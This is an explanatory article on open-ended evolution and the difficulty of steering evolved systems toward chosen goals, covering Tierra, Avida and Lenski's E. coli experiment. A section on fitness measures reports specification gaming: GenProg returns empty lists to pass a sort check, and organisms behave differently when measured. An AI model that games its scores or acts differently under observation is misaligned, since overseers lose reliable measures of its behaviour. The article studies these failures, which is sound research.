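# Open-ended evolution and whether evolved intelligence can be steered toward chosen goals

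## What open-ended evolution is and what steering it would mean

Open-ended evolution is evolution that keeps producing new and more complex forms, with no fixed end point. The standard example is life on Earth, which has produced perhaps a trillion species of microbes alone over some four billion years. Most scientists believe its evolution is still open-ended. The term comes from artificial life, a field that studies lifelike processes by building them, mostly in software. *On Creativity and Open-Endedness* (2024) traces the term to papers from the 1990s.

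One branch of evolution led to human intelligence, and some AI researchers hope to produce machine intelligence by running a similar process on computers. Steering an evolutionary process means acting on it so that its products have properties someone chose beforehand, as farmers do when they breed cattle. It is much less clear that anyone could steer a process that is meant to keep producing surprises, particularly when the chosen property is what the resulting minds want.

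### Evolution in a population of bit strings

A simple computer program can illustrate evolution. It starts with a hundred strings of 0s and 1s, each four digits long. In every round, it copies some strings and deletes others, keeping the total at a hundred. Occasionally a copying error flips, removes or adds a digit, and these errors supply variation. Copies otherwise match their parents, so a string that has grown to five digits will mostly have five-digit offspring, which is heredity. If the program favours longer strings when choosing what to copy, that preference is selection. A string's fitness is how successfully it reproduces, which here depends only on its length.

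The genotype is the exact sequence of digits that the program copies. The phenotype is what the genotype produces and what selection acts on, which in this case is just the length. So 0110 and 1011 are different genotypes with the same phenotype. After a while, five-digit strings fill the population, then six-digit ones, and the average length keeps rising until the computer runs out of memory.

Evolution does not require DNA. In *Evolved Open-Endedness in Cultural Evolution*, Borg, Buskell and colleagues follow the philosopher Daniel Dennett in treating evolution as an algorithm. Adaptive forms become more common wherever reproduction, variation and selection occur together, whether what is copied is a gene, a program or a way of catching fish.

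### Why there is no agreed test

*Open-Ended Evolution*, the report of a 2015 workshop in York by Taylor, Bedau and colleagues, loosely defines an open-ended system as one that can continually produce novel organisms without settling into a state beyond which nothing fundamentally new occurs. The bit strings, which come from a footnote that presents them as a warning, arguably qualify because each new record length is a new adaptation, but nobody thinks they are what the field is looking for. In 2019 Arend Hintze published a real program with much the same effect. *The Importance of Open-Endedness (for the Sake of Open-Endedness)* (2020) recounts that the program supposedly met every requirement anyone had proposed. In *An Overview of Open-Ended Evolution* (2019), Packard, Bedau and colleagues call its diversity trivial because the entities differ from one another but are statistically very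 much the same.

An obvious fix is to require growing complexity as well, but researchers disagree about whether to do so. *Defining and simulating open-ended novelty* (Banzhaf, Baumgaertner and colleagues, 2016) leaves the question open with its rough definition, "the ability to continuously produce novelty and/or complexity". At York, Alastair Channon objected that if complexity is part of the definition, researchers can't ask whether open-ended evolution *causes* complexity.

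Channon preferred to measure accumulated adaptive success. The best-known measure, sometimes called the ALife Test, dates from 1998 and tracks how many traits are present, how many new adaptive traits appear and persist, and how much activity has built up per trait. To pass, a system must never stop producing new adaptive traits that persist, and at least one of the other two quantities must grow without bound. Borg and colleagues think this is still the best method available, though they admit that few people use it. Channon's own simulated world, Geb, passes, but the longer it runs, the harder it is to see by eye what behaviour has evolved, so it is hard to say how meaningful the result is.

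Counting is also limited because statistics cover only the kinds of thing that somebody specified in advance, as Packard and colleagues point out, while the interest lies in kinds that nobody specified. For example, a program that tallies cells will miss cells joining into bodies. The York participants concluded that open-endedness comes in several kinds and has no single simple test. The 2019 overview sorts the kinds into interesting new entities and interactions, the evolution of evolvability (a lineage's capacity to produce useful heritable variation), major transitions such as the one from cells to bodies, and shifts in meaning. Its authors could not agree on the best categories and conceded that "interesting" is vague and subjective. *Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution Through Undecidability Mechanisms in Random Boolean Networks* (2025) still reports no full consensus on a definition.

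The dispute would matter less if an artificial system clearly produced as much novelty as nature does. So far, most artificial systems plateau in complexity, according to *Exploring Flow-Lenia Universes with a Curiosity-driven AI Scientist* (2025).

### Novel yet learnable

One way out is to make the judge part of the definition. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, start from a system that produces a sequence of artefacts, which may be organisms, programs or anything else. An observer who has seen everything up to time $t$ tries to predict the artefact that will appear at a later time $T$. The loss $\ell(t,T)$ measures how badly the prediction misses, and $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over whatever chance is involved. The system is *novel* for this observer if

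$$\forall t,\ \forall T>t,\ \exists T'>T:\quad \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T')]>\mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)].$$

In words: freeze the observer's knowledge at any moment, pick any future artefact, and a still less predictable one comes later. The system is *learnable* if

$$\forall T,\ \forall t<T,\ \forall t' \text{ with } t<t'<T:\quad \mathbb{E}[\ell(t',T)]<\mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)],$$

so that seeing more of the history always improves the prediction. A system is open-ended for an observer when both conditions hold.

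A television showing random static is not open-ended, because the observer soon learns that it is static and then finds no frame harder to predict than any other. A television that somebody keeps switching to arbitrary new kinds of noise is not open-ended either. It keeps surprising the observer, but seeing earlier kinds doesn't help the observer predict the next. The papers of a good research laboratory can be open-ended to a student at another laboratory. Later papers are increasingly far from what the student now knows, but reading the earlier ones makes them easier to predict.

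Whether a system counts as open-ended depends on who is observing it and for how long. Hughes and colleagues discuss AdA, an agent that learns in a simulated world with 25 billion possible task variants. Its new abilities start to level off after about a month of training, so the researchers consider it open-ended only over that month.

Unfortunately, the bit strings can also meet both conditions. Suppose the longest string grows each round by an amount that is partly chance, independent from round to round, with variance $\sigma^2$. The best forecast made at time $t$ then misses the length at time $T$ by an expected squared error of about $(T-t)\sigma^2$. That error grows as $T$ increases and shrinks as $t$ approaches $T$, as the two conditions require. Excluding the strings requires judging their length uninteresting to predict. Hughes and colleagues leave that judgement to the observer,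 so whatever the loss measures counts as interesting. The choice of $\ell$ therefore still involves the subjective judgement that was a problem for the earlier definitions, but the formula lets experiments check the claim once somebody has fixed an observer.

If a system's products become ever harder to predict, as novelty in this sense requires, the people running it cannot specify in advance what they will get. They may still be able to guarantee that it has some property. For example, if a rule deletes every string that doesn't begin with 1, nobody can say what the population will look like after a million rounds, except that every string in it will begin with 1. It is much harder to say whether a goal could ever be guaranteed in the same way.

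### Search with and without a target

In most machine learning, someone defines a measure of the result they want, and an algorithm adjusts a system until it scores well. *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman, 2020) calls this directed search. It uses "open-ended search" for any algorithm, evolutionary or not, that keeps producing novelty instead of converging on one set result.

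There are two decent reasons to give up the target. First, a goal can be easy to state but hard to formalise. Cisneros (2022), in *Unsupervised Learning in Complex Systems*, gives the example of telling a walking robot "don't fall over", which is very hard to turn into a formula that covers every terrain and every broken limb. Second, even if someone writes the formula, it may mislead the search, because a difficult result is often reached through stepping stones, intermediate forms that look nothing like it and score badly. There is some evidence for this from POET, a program that evolves obstacle courses together with the agents that have to cross them and occasionally moves an agent from one course to another. According to Hughes and colleagues, its agents end up crossing courses that direct optimisation cannot solve.

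In *AI-GAs* (2019), the computer scientist Jeff Clune makes the most ambitious use of the idea. He contrasts two routes to general AI, meaning AI about as smart as people or smarter. On the manual route, researchers discover the building blocks of intelligence one at a time and then have to fit dozens or hundreds of them together. An AI-generating algorithm would instead learn all of this by searching for network architectures and the learning rules that run in them, and by generating the environments in which to learn.

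Clune argues that learned systems have repeatedly displaced hand-made ones, first in computer vision and then elsewhere, and that a simple algorithm should make good use of growing computing power. The boldest argument is that this is "the only approach that we are certain can work", because Darwinian evolution has already produced intelligence. Clune thought this approach was more likely than the manual one to succeed first, but was highly uncertain.

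The argument from Darwin shows that evolution can produce intelligence, but evolution used what Clune calls unfathomable amounts of computation, and we can't infer the failure rate from one success. Standish noted in *Open-Ended Artificial Evolution* that the anthropic principle applies to the biosphere but not to artificial-life models. Anyone who asks how intelligence evolved must live somewhere that it did. The argument also doesn't show that anyone can choose which kind of intelligence evolves. Clune expects different runs to produce different kinds of minds, including alien cultures, and lists this as an attraction, but this variety is the 
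difficulty for anyone who wants a particular kind of mind.

An AI-generating algorithm need not be open-ended, since one designed only to pass a Turing test could stop once it passed. *Richard Socher's startup is teaching AI to build itself* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports on Recursive, a $4.65 billion investor-backed company that aims to have AI produce AI. Its chief executive dismisses catastrophe scenarios as elaborate science fiction.

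### Three levels of objective

Ecoffet and colleagues draw a distinction that helps show what could go wrong. The *ideal objective* is what the person running the search wants, the *explicit incentives* are what the search actually rewards, and the *agent incentives* are what an evolved agent pursues.

In their example, the owner of a robot vacuum cleaner wants a clean floor and rewards the robot for the dirt it collects. A robot that punctures its own bag can keep collecting the same dirt forever, earning a high score while the floor stays dirty, so the explicit incentives do not match the ideal objective.

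If such robots evolve in a house where dust gathers only on dark rugs, a controller that heads for dark patches collects as much dust as one that heads for dust, and both reproduce equally well. In a house with black tiles and pale carpets, the controller that heads for dark patches will stay on the clean tiles. Its score drops because the agent's incentives no longer match the explicit ones. Ecoffet and colleagues see the same pattern in human desires such as hunger, which once tracked survival better than they do now.

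The remaining gap, between what the agent pursues and what the owner wants, can open or close independently of the score. A robot that had come to pursue clean floors for their own sake would leave its bag intact. It would score lower than the robot that punctures its bag, but it would serve the owner better than the scoring rule did. Ecoffet and colleagues argue that in open-ended search it may be desirable for agents to outgrow the incentives that produced them. However, a robot that does so and scores lower as a result will also leave fewer copies.

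In directed search the score nearly always measures what the experimenter wants directly, but in open-ended search it is often only a guess about which conditions will produce creative results. For example, someone hoping to evolve a benevolent general intelligence might reward survival and reproduction, though neither is a measure of intelligence or benevolence. Ecoffet and colleagues compare the experimenter to the regulator of an economy, who sets rules and then waits to see what people build.

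### Where a designer can act, and what counts as success

The regulator has some ways to steer evolution. The most familiar is the selection rule, which determines which individuals leave copies. But the rule works only on visible differences, so it could not select between the dust-seeker and the dark-patch-seeker, which behaved identically until the house changed.

A designer can also change the environment. AdA levelled off partly because its tasks were too limited, and a richer environment might have let it improve further. But changing one part of a connected environment also affects other parts. People released cane toads in Australia to solve one problem, and the toads caused severe ecological damage without solving it.

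Another way to steer evolution is to change the source of variation. If the bit-string program cannot insert digits, no string will ever become longer than the longest one already there, however strongly selection favours length. Hughes and colleagues suggest that language models, because they have learned from human writing, can propose changes that make sense to people, whereas random mutation mostly produces rubbish. They suggest the models can also help to choose among the results.

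The last way to steer evolution is through the order in which stages are built and fixed. Borg and colleagues describe "tall" evolution, in which each step could only have followed the one before. For example, people who fish by throwing rocks may tie a cord to the rock and eventually develop nets, while people who use sticks may develop spears. Switching paths is easy early on, but later it means giving up everything built on the earlier steps. This is lock-in, in which a feature becomes very hard to change because later ones depend on it. A designer might use lock-in by introducing the desired trait early, though an early mistake would be just as hard to change.

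Nobody yet knows how to use these controls reliably. Ecoffet and colleagues propose looking for reliable "levers" by trying many combinations of selection pressure and environment, and by splitting a run into copies with different random seeds to see how far they diverge. They offered few confident recommendations in 2020, and in 2024 Hughes and colleagues still called it an open problem to direct such a system without ending its open-endedness.

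Success at steering could mean predicting what kind of outcome a search will have, choosing the abilities of what evolves, or choosing its goals. Prediction would be a partial success, but it doesn't give the designer any power to change the outcome. Choosing abilities would still leave the goals open if the orthogonality thesis is right, which holds that an agent's capability and its goals can vary independently. Ecoffet and colleagues think the thesis has relatively strong philosophical support. They add that if there are objective moral truths, which philosophers dispute, capable agents might be more likely to converge on them unaided.

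Another question is whether the designer can choose the goals and, separately, make them last. If the designer stops deleting the strings that begin with 0, copying errors will soon scramble the first digit, since a leading 1 does nothing for length. A goal that leaves its owner with fewer copies is even less likely to last, because selection works against it as soon as the designer stops protecting it.

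## Tierra and Avida: self-copying programs with and without set tasks

Thomas Ray, an ecologist at the University of Delaware, built a digital world of short computer programs that copy themselves. Nobody sets them a task or scores them, and the programs that leave the most copies become common. Ray (1991), in *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*, called this world Tierra, Spanish for Earth. In most earlier simulations of evolution, as with the bit strings, the simulator did the copying and applied selection criteria its programmer had chosen. Ray thought this made those simulations "dead ended, not alive".

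Other researchers built Avida two years after Tierra. It also contains self-copying programs, but the experimenter can reward them for carrying out set tasks. Comparing the two systems gives a first idea of how far a designer's rewards can steer evolution.

### How Tierra works

Tierra is a simulated computer that runs inside a real one. In ordinary machine code, almost any random change produces a program that doesn't work, so Ray designed a small language of 32 instructions that tolerates errors better. Ray also kept the programs inside a simulation, where they are only data, because he worried that programs evolving directly on a real computer might turn into viruses that would be hard to eradicate.

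The memory, or "soup", usually holds 60,000 instructions. Ray starts a run with one hand-written program, the ancestor, which is 80 instructions long. The ancestor finds the marker patterns at its own beginning and end and subtracts one address from the other to get its length. It reserves a block of memory of that length and copies itself there one instruction at a time. The copy then becomes a separate program with its own simulated processor, and the ancestor reserves another block and begins again. The processors take turns running. A program can write only to its own blocks of memory, but it can read and run its neighbours' instructions.

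Programs vary because Tierra introduces copying errors, flipping a bit about once in every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied. It also flips bits anywhere in memory at a lower rate. The ancestor's descendants fill the soup after the system has run about 400,000 instructions. From then on, a routine called the reaper makes room by deleting programs from the top of a queue. New programs join at the bottom, and programs that generate errors as they run move up, so the reaper mostly removes old programs and faulty ones.

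### Parasites that nobody planned

The best-known result began with a mutation that flipped a single bit. In the ancestor, the pattern 1100 marks the start of the copying routine, and 1110 marks the end of the program. The mutation turns the first pattern into the second, so a program born with it calculates its length as 45 and copies only its first 45 instructions. Its offspring lack the copying routine, but they can still reproduce because their search for it extends into neighbouring memory, and they run a neighbour's routine instead.

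Ray called these programs parasites. They are little more than half as long as their hosts, so they copy faster and spread until hosts become scarce. Then their numbers fall, because too few of them have a working copying routine within reach. Parasites typically appeared within the first few million instructions, which took less than an hour on Ray's laptop.

Some 79-instruction programs resisted the parasites, and a 51-instruction parasite then evolved that could live off these resistant hosts. Ray also found 80-instruction hyper-parasites. When a parasite runs a hyper-parasite's copying routine, it loses control of its processor, which from then on copies the hyper-parasite. The hyper-parasites drove the parasites extinct. Next, 61-instruction programs evolved that could reproduce only next to similar programs, followed by 27-instruction cheaters that sat between those neighbours and captured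 the processor as it passed from one to the other. Programs could also become shorter without exploiting other programs. The shortest one in Ray's archive that could copy itself unaided had 22 instructions.

Ray designed none of these. The ancestor was a program for debugging the simulator, and Ray gave it no ability except copying. He told the University of Delaware's Messenger that the only other things he predefined were the "physics and chemistry of the universe they live in". But the physics mattered a great deal, since parasites could exist only because Ray let programs run each other's instructions. In an interview with O'Neill (2003) in *Digital Evolution*, the biologist Francisco Ayala objected to digital evolution in general, saying that "Computers can give you only what you put in." That is true of the rules, but someone can know the rules without knowing which programs will do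 well under them.

Ray could steer evolution in one way. The processor time a program gets on each turn depends on its length, and he could set the formula to favour short programs, long ones or neither. Favouring short programs produced many small parasites. Favouring long ones usually produced programs that grew to several hundred instructions and stopped there, although in one run they passed 23,000. With no preference, lengths stayed in the 80s for at least 178 million executed instructions, then jumped to between 400 and 800 within one or two million. The formula influenced how long the programs became but did not specify how they would survive and reproduce.

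Ray presents this freedom as an advantage because the programs in effect evolve their own fitness criteria by exploiting one another. But he also quotes the theorist Cariani's warning that such devices would not be useful for our purposes, because their criteria might well diverge from ours.

### Measuring when novelty stops

After an early burst of variety, Tierra appears to stop producing anything new. Standish measured the complexity of its programs and found no growth. Evita, a close relative of Tierra, suggests a reason. Its programs copy themselves on a grid but cannot run one another's code, so they can improve only their copying speed. Bedau, Snyder and colleagues (1997), in *A Comparison of Evolutionary Activity in Artificial Evolving Systems*, found that most of the improvement came at the very beginning. After that, new genotypes kept replacing old ones but were no better.

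Mark Bedau and Norman Packard had devised evolutionary activity statistics to tell this kind of drift from adaptation. Each component of a system, which may be a gene, a genotype or a family of species, has a counter $a_i(t)$. The counter records how many time steps component $i$ has existed by time $t$, provided that it is still there. If $D(t)$ is the number of components present, the total activity and the mean activity are

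$$A(t)=\sum_i a_i(t),\qquad \bar{A}(t)=\frac{A(t)}{D(t)}.$$

For example, if three genotypes have existed for 5, 10 and 15 steps, the total is 30 and the mean is 10.

A genotype can also last a long time through luck. To allow for this, the researchers run a "neutral shadow" of the experiment, in which births and deaths happen at the same times as in the real run but chance alone decides which individuals reproduce and which die. A genotype counts as an adaptation only if it lasts longer than chance would explain. Bedau, Snyder and Packard (1998) used these statistics in *A Classification of Long-Term Evolutionary Dynamics* to sort systems into three classes, according to whether adaptive activity is absent, bounded or unbounded. They put the fossil record in the unbounded class. Echo, John Holland's model in which agents fight, trade and mate, did not qualify, though they had considered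 it an especially promising candidate.

The comparison with fossils is rough. The components are genotypes in the artificial systems but families of species in the fossil record, and recent fossils are more plentiful than old ones, which can exaggerate the rise in the fossil data. But a bias in the fossils can't explain why the artificial curves flatten.

In their 1997 paper, Bedau and colleagues suspected that life on Earth keeps evolving because new organisms create new niches for others. They thought the artificial worlds lacked this, and doubted that more space or time would be enough. Tierra had some of it, since hosts created a niche for parasites and parasites created one for hyper-parasites. They conjectured that Tierra would level off anyway, but had not tested this.

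Geb was the first artificial system to pass the ALife Test, which uses these statistics. Channon (2006) criticised the way the test corrected for non-adaptive persistence and revised it, and Geb passed the revised version too. In *Maximum Individual Complexity is Indefinitely Scalable in Geb*, Channon later concluded that Geb's most complex individuals become more complex when the world is larger and each individual may have more neurons. At that point, Geb was still the only artificial system to have passed the revised test.

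Passing a statistical test for open-endedness is of limited use to someone who wants to steer evolution. Borg and colleagues point out that the statistics do not show whether new traits build on earlier ones or merely recombine them. *Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution Through Undecidability Mechanisms in Random Boolean Networks* similarly argues that classifying a system as open-ended does not explain how it became open-ended. Without that explanation, a designer doesn't know what to change.

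### Rewarding tasks in Avida

Christoph Adami, Charles Ofria and C. Titus Brown created Avida in 1993 at the California Institute of Technology. *Evolving Digital Ecological Networks* (Fortuna, Zaman and colleagues, 2013) reports that it became the most widely used system for studying digital evolution. Adami told O'Neill that the most important difference from Tierra is that programs in Avida can earn rewards for computations. They receive extra processor time, which lets them copy themselves faster. Programs still succeed by reproducing, but the experimenter chooses which computations help them do it.

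*The evolutionary origin of complex features*, by Lenski, Ofria and colleagues (2003), used Avida to study how evolution can produce something complicated. The study focused on a logic function called EQU, for "equals". A program performing EQU takes two strings of 32 binary digits and outputs a third, with a 1 wherever the two match and a 0 wherever they differ. Avida's language has 26 instructions, and only one, NAND, is a logic operation. It gives 0 if both inputs are 1, and otherwise gives 1. EQU requires at least five NAND operations, more than any other function of one or two inputs, and many other instructions to move the digits around.

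The experimenters also rewarded eight simpler functions. A function that needs at least $n$ NAND operations multiplies a program's processor time by $2^n$, so the simplest ones double it and EQU multiplies it by 32. These multipliers compound, so a program that performs all nine functions gets $2^{25}$, or about 34 million, times as much processor time as a program of the same length that performs none. To earn a reward, a program must get all 32 digits right, and it can earn each reward only once in its life.

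Every population began with 3,600 copies of a hand-written, 50-instruction ancestor that could copy itself but could not perform any of the functions. The experimenters then varied which functions they rewarded.

| Functions rewarded | Populations | Populations that evolved EQU |
|---|---|---|
| EQU and all eight simpler functions | 50 | 23 (46%) |
| EQU and six or seven of the simpler functions | 360 | 124 (34%) |
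| EQU alone | 50 | 0 |

The populations rewarded only for EQU failed to evolve it because a program halfway to EQU earned nothing, so selection did not preserve the parts. They failed even though EQU still multiplied processor time by 32 and they went through more genotypes, an average of 21.5 million each, against 12.2 million where every function was rewarded. They went through more because their programs tended to be shorter and to reproduce faster.

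Lenski and colleagues examined one successful population closely. The first program in it that could perform EQU had 60 instructions, and replacing any one of 35 of them with a blank destroyed that ability. Simpler functions also depended on 22 of those 35. Much of the code for EQU had thus evolved while programs were being rewarded for simpler functions, and a single mutation completed it.

The line of descent leading to that program had 111 steps at which an offspring differed genetically from its parent. Of these, 45 raised fitness, 48 made no difference and 18 lowered it. Most of the harmful steps did little damage, but two cut fitness by more than half. One of those two destroyed the program's ability to perform NAND immediately before EQU appeared. Only two individuals ever had that damaged genotype, and one of their offspring had the mutation that produced EQU. When the researchers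 reversed the harmful mutation in the program that performed EQU, it lost that ability.

In five of the 23 successful populations, the mutation just before the decisive one was harmful when it occurred, and in three of those five, EQU depended on that harmful mutation. A breeder who deleted every offspring that did worse than its parent would have blocked those three routes. Other routes might still have worked, but stricter selection does not necessarily make a population more likely to reach the target.

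### What the intermediate rewards could and could not steer

Rewarding intermediate steps clearly worked here, and the experimenters didn't need to find exactly the right ones, since any given step could be left out as long as there were enough others. They tried all 36 ways of leaving one or two of the simpler functions unrewarded, with ten populations for each, and EQU evolved in at least one of the ten every time. The drop from 46% to 34% was small enough that chance could plausibly explain it.

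Under the same rewards, populations evolved EQU by different routes and with different designs. It first appeared after 51 to 721 steps and depended on 17 to 43 instructions. In 20 of the 23 successful populations, the mutation that produced EQU also destroyed at least one simpler function that the parent could perform. EQU persisted because its reward was larger than the rewards lost.

Lenski and colleagues anticipated the objection that they had "stacked the deck" by choosing a function that could be built from other useful ones. They replied that this is exactly what evolutionary theory requires. That is a good defence of Darwin, but less reassuring for someone who wants to steer evolution. The experimenters knew that EQU could be built from NAND operations, and they could work out how many of these each simpler function needed. Nobody has a comparable list of parts for general intelligence,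 let alone for benevolence. Even for something as simple as EQU, rewarding only the final result failed every time. People evolving images on the website Picbreeder ran into a related difficulty.

Parasites may offer another way to encourage complex functions without the experimenter choosing each step. In later versions of Avida, parasites take processor time from hosts, but a parasite can infect a host only if the two perform a function in common. Hosts therefore benefit from switching to functions that the parasites lack. *Coevolution Drives the Emergence of Complex Traits and Promotes Evolvability* reports that such parasites led hosts to evolve more complex functions. This resembles the supply of new niches that Bedau and colleagues thought artificial worlds lacked. The experimenter still has to design how the parasites attack, but not a full series of rewards, and has less control over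 which functions the hosts evolve.

Avida also makes it cheap to restart evolution many times from the same point, which helps to show how far results depend on chance.

### High scores for the wrong thing

The reward for EQU was unusually precise because the experimenters wanted a particular output and could check every digit of it. Most of what people want from evolution is harder to score. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects first-hand accounts of what can happen in those cases.

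The researcher Krcah tried to evolve simulated creatures that could jump, and scored each by the greatest height its centre of gravity reached. Some creatures got high scores just by being tall towers that never moved. Krcah then changed the measure to the height reached by whichever block had started closest to the ground. This produced a creature with a large head on a long thin pole. It kicked its foot off the ground and fell head first, swinging the foot high into the air. It scored almost ten times better than earlier creatures without jumping.

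In another case, researchers used GenProg, a system that evolves repairs for faulty software, to fix a sorting program that sometimes failed. They scored each repair by whether the numbers in its output were in order. GenProg produced a version that passed by always returning an empty list, which has no numbers out of order.

A third experiment was meant to evolve neural networks that learned which foods were poisonous. The experimenters randomised the foods' edibility in every generation so that the networks would have to relearn it, but they always presented food and poison alternately. The best networks ignored the item presented and reversed whatever had happened last time, so they scored well without learning anything about food. This is the same kind of failure as the dark-patch-seeking robot's. The trick stopped working when the experimenters shuffled the order.

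The collection also includes a case in which digital organisms came to behave differently when a researcher was measuring them.

These stories call for caution because they are entertaining. Lehman and colleagues asked for anecdotes on mailing lists, received 90 submissions and picked 32 for what they call a "greatest hits" collection. Nobody counted the experiments in which a fitness measure worked as intended, so the collection can't show how often such measures fail. Lehman (2019), in *Evolutionary Computation and AI Safety*, writes that nearly everyone who works with evolutionary algorithms has met the problem. That suggests the problem is common, but it is the judgement of one researcher, who also led the collection, and not a survey result.

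However common such cases are, the anecdotes show that competent people can choose a measure that looks sensible, get excellent scores, and still not get what they wanted. They also show that people can often fix the measure once they notice the problem. In the GenProg cases, changing the score or forbidding certain behaviour eventually produced properly repaired programs.

Selection bias may also make the problem look smaller than it is, because researchers can't submit stories about failures they never noticed. Krcah found the somersaulting creatures by watching them move, but someone who looked only at the scores would have thought they were record jumpers.

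## The E. coli long-term experiment: does evolution repeat itself?

In Avida, populations that started from the same program under the same rewards did not all evolve EQU. If identical starts can lead to different outcomes, setting the starting conditions is not enough to steer evolution toward a chosen outcome. How far evolution can be steered therefore depends partly on how often it repeats itself.

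The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould made the question of whether evolution repeats itself famous in his 1989 book *Wonderful Life*. He imagined rewinding the tape of life to the distant past and playing it again, and wrote, "I doubt that anything like Homo sapiens would ever evolve again". *Contingency and determinism in evolution* (Blount, Lenski and Losos, 2018) points out that Gould used "contingency" for two ideas. One is that identical starts can lead to different outcomes by chance. The other is that an outcome depends on what happened earlier, so a small early change can alter everything after it. A designer could not control the chance differences, but could use the dependence on earlier events by arranging the one that mattered, if they knew which it was.

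Simon Conway Morris, also a palaeontologist, argued that "the evolutionary routes are many, but the destinations are limited". The evidence is convergence, in which lineages independently evolve similar features. Conway Morris (2010), in *Evolution: like any other science it is predictable*, notes that bacteria and archaea, two groups of single-celled organisms, each evolved a rotating motor for swimming. Anole lizards independently evolved much the same set of body types on Cuba, Hispaniola, Jamaica and Puerto Rico.

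Species also evolve different solutions to the same problem. Woodpeckers and the aye-aye, a lemur, both dig grubs out of dead wood, but woodpeckers use their beaks and the aye-aye uses a finger. It is hard to tell from a list of examples how common convergence is. Closely related species may also evolve the same traits because they inherited the same starting point, in which case the repetition is an effect of history. A better test needs identical populations, identical conditions and a way to restart evolution from an earlier point.

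### Twelve populations from one ancestor

Richard Lenski, who also led the Avida study of EQU, set up such a test in 1988. He founded twelve populations of the bacterium *E. coli* from a single clone, identical except for a harmless genetic marker in six of them. Every day, researchers move 1% of each population into fresh liquid containing a little glucose. Before the next transfer, the bacteria multiply a hundredfold, which takes $\log_2 100\approx 6.6$ generations. This strain doesn't exchange genes and the populations never mix, so they change only through mutation, selection and chance. Every 500 generations, the researchers freeze samples, which they can revive years later.

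All twelve populations changed in many of the same ways. They became fitter, quickly at first and then more slowly, their cells became larger, and they lost the ability to grow on the sugar ribose. *What is adaptation by natural selection?* (2017) reports that a typical population gained about 70% in fitness over 50,000 generations, while a typical pair of populations differed by only a few percent. At least three genes had mutated in every population, though rarely in exactly the same place. Blount and colleagues surveyed 51 evolution experiments and found that populations often evolve similar overall fitness while differing more in their particular traits and still more in their DNA.

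One big exception involved citrate. The liquid contains about twelve times as much citrate as glucose. The citrate comes from a recipe published in 1950 for work with penicillin, and it wasn't included as food. *E. coli* normally can't take in citrate when oxygen is present, and microbiologists use this inability to help define the species.

In January 2003, Tim Cooper noticed during the daily transfer that one population was much cloudier than the others. Earlier cloudy cultures had all been contaminated, so the laboratory discarded this one and restarted the population from the sample frozen at generation 33,000. It turned cloudy again within weeks because the bacteria were growing on the citrate. None of the other eleven populations had evolved this ability after more than 65,000 generations.

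The ability to use citrate could easily have disappeared from this population too. Citrate users rose from about 0.5% of the population at generation 31,500 to 19% at generation 32,500, then fell to about 1% at generation 33,000, probably because a competing lineage had become better at using glucose. They took over only after further mutations had improved their use of citrate.

### Replaying the tape from frozen samples

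Two explanations were plausible for a success that came so late and only once. It might have needed one extremely rare mutation, which could have occurred in any population at any time. Or it might have needed an ordinary mutation that worked only in bacteria already carrying certain earlier mutations. Zachary Blount, Christina Borland and Lenski tested these explanations in a 2008 paper. *The Evolution of a Key Innovation in an Experimental Population* (Blount, 2011) reprints it. They revived bacteria from 16 points in the population's past, choosing only cells that could not use citrate, and let them evolve again. If only a rare mutation was needed, old and recent samples should be equally likely to evolve citrate use.

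| Replay | Cultures | New citrate-using mutants | Generations of the samples that produced them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily transfers for about 3,700 generations | 72 | 4 | 30,500; 31,500; 32,500 |
| Plates with citrate as the food, 59 days | 340 | 5 | 32,000; 32,500 |
| Larger version on citrate plates, 45 days | 2,800 | 8 | 20,000; 27,000; 31,000; 31,500; 32,000 |

Of these cultures, 852 came from samples taken before generation 20,000, and none of them produced a citrate user. The other 2,360 cultures produced 17. If every sample had been equally likely to produce one, the chance of results skewed this far towards later generations would have been 0.9% in the first replay, 0.07% in the second and 8% in the third. The third result is weak on its own, but the combined probability for all three is below 0.01%.

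Blount calls the earlier change potentiation. A potentiating mutation makes a later mutation more likely to let the bacteria use citrate, but does not give them that ability itself. Even in potentiated bacteria, the ability arose only about once in $1.5\times10^{12}$ cell divisions, hundreds of times less often than a typical change to a single letter of DNA. The researchers tested 8.4 trillion ancestral cells without finding one mutant, so they could only set an upper limit on the ancestor's rate. They also checked whether the later bacteria simply mutated more by comparing mutation rates for an unrelated trait, which were within 1% of each other.

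Genome sequencing later showed that the final step was an accidental duplication of a stretch of DNA. *E. coli* has a gene for a citrate transporter, but it is normally off when oxygen is present. The duplication put a copy of this gene next to a switch that stays on when oxygen is present. Extra copies of the new arrangement then made the bacteria better at using citrate.

The role of the potentiating mutations is less obvious. *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment* (Leon, D'Alton and colleagues, 2018) found that using citrate would have been slightly beneficial even to the ancestor. But other mutants were then improving so fast on glucose that a weak citrate user could not have kept up. The adaptations to glucose then made citrate use harmful for a while. Later mutations made it slightly beneficial again, and some of these seem to have helped the bacteria grow on acetate, a waste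 product of growth on glucose. By then large improvements on glucose had become rare, so weak citrate users could survive long enough to improve. On this account, the population's history affected both how easily a citrate user could arise and whether it would last.

This is a problem for anyone who wants to steer evolution by selection. A breeder watching the population at generation 25,000 would have seen nothing to select, since the only known sign of potentiation was a higher rate of an extremely rare mutation. Blount and colleagues describe another population in Lenski's experiment, in which the less fit of two early lineages eventually won. When researchers restarted evolution from both, the less fit lineage tended to win again because it was more likely to produce large beneficial mutations, so a breeder who kept only the fittest bacteria would have discarded the more evolvable ones.

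### Faster evolution under direct selection

Other microbiologists doubted that citrate use was so hard to evolve. Van Hofwegen, Hovde and Minnich (*Rapid evolution of citrate utilization by Escherichia coli by direct selection*, 2016) directly selected for growth on citrate in *E. coli* that had not been through Lenski's experiment. They obtained the same class of mutants far sooner, and concluded that the rarity in Lenski's experiment was an artefact of its conditions. Blount and colleagues accept that the mutants appeared, but stress that getting them took prolonged, intense and focused selection.

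The choice of strain also matters. The transporter brings in citrate by pushing out a smaller molecule such as succinate, so a cell wastes food unless a second transporter brings the succinate back. A 2025 letter from the same critics, *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype*, explains that the common laboratory strain K-12 switches on the second transporter whenever succinate is present. Lenski's strain, B, needs an extra mutation to do so.

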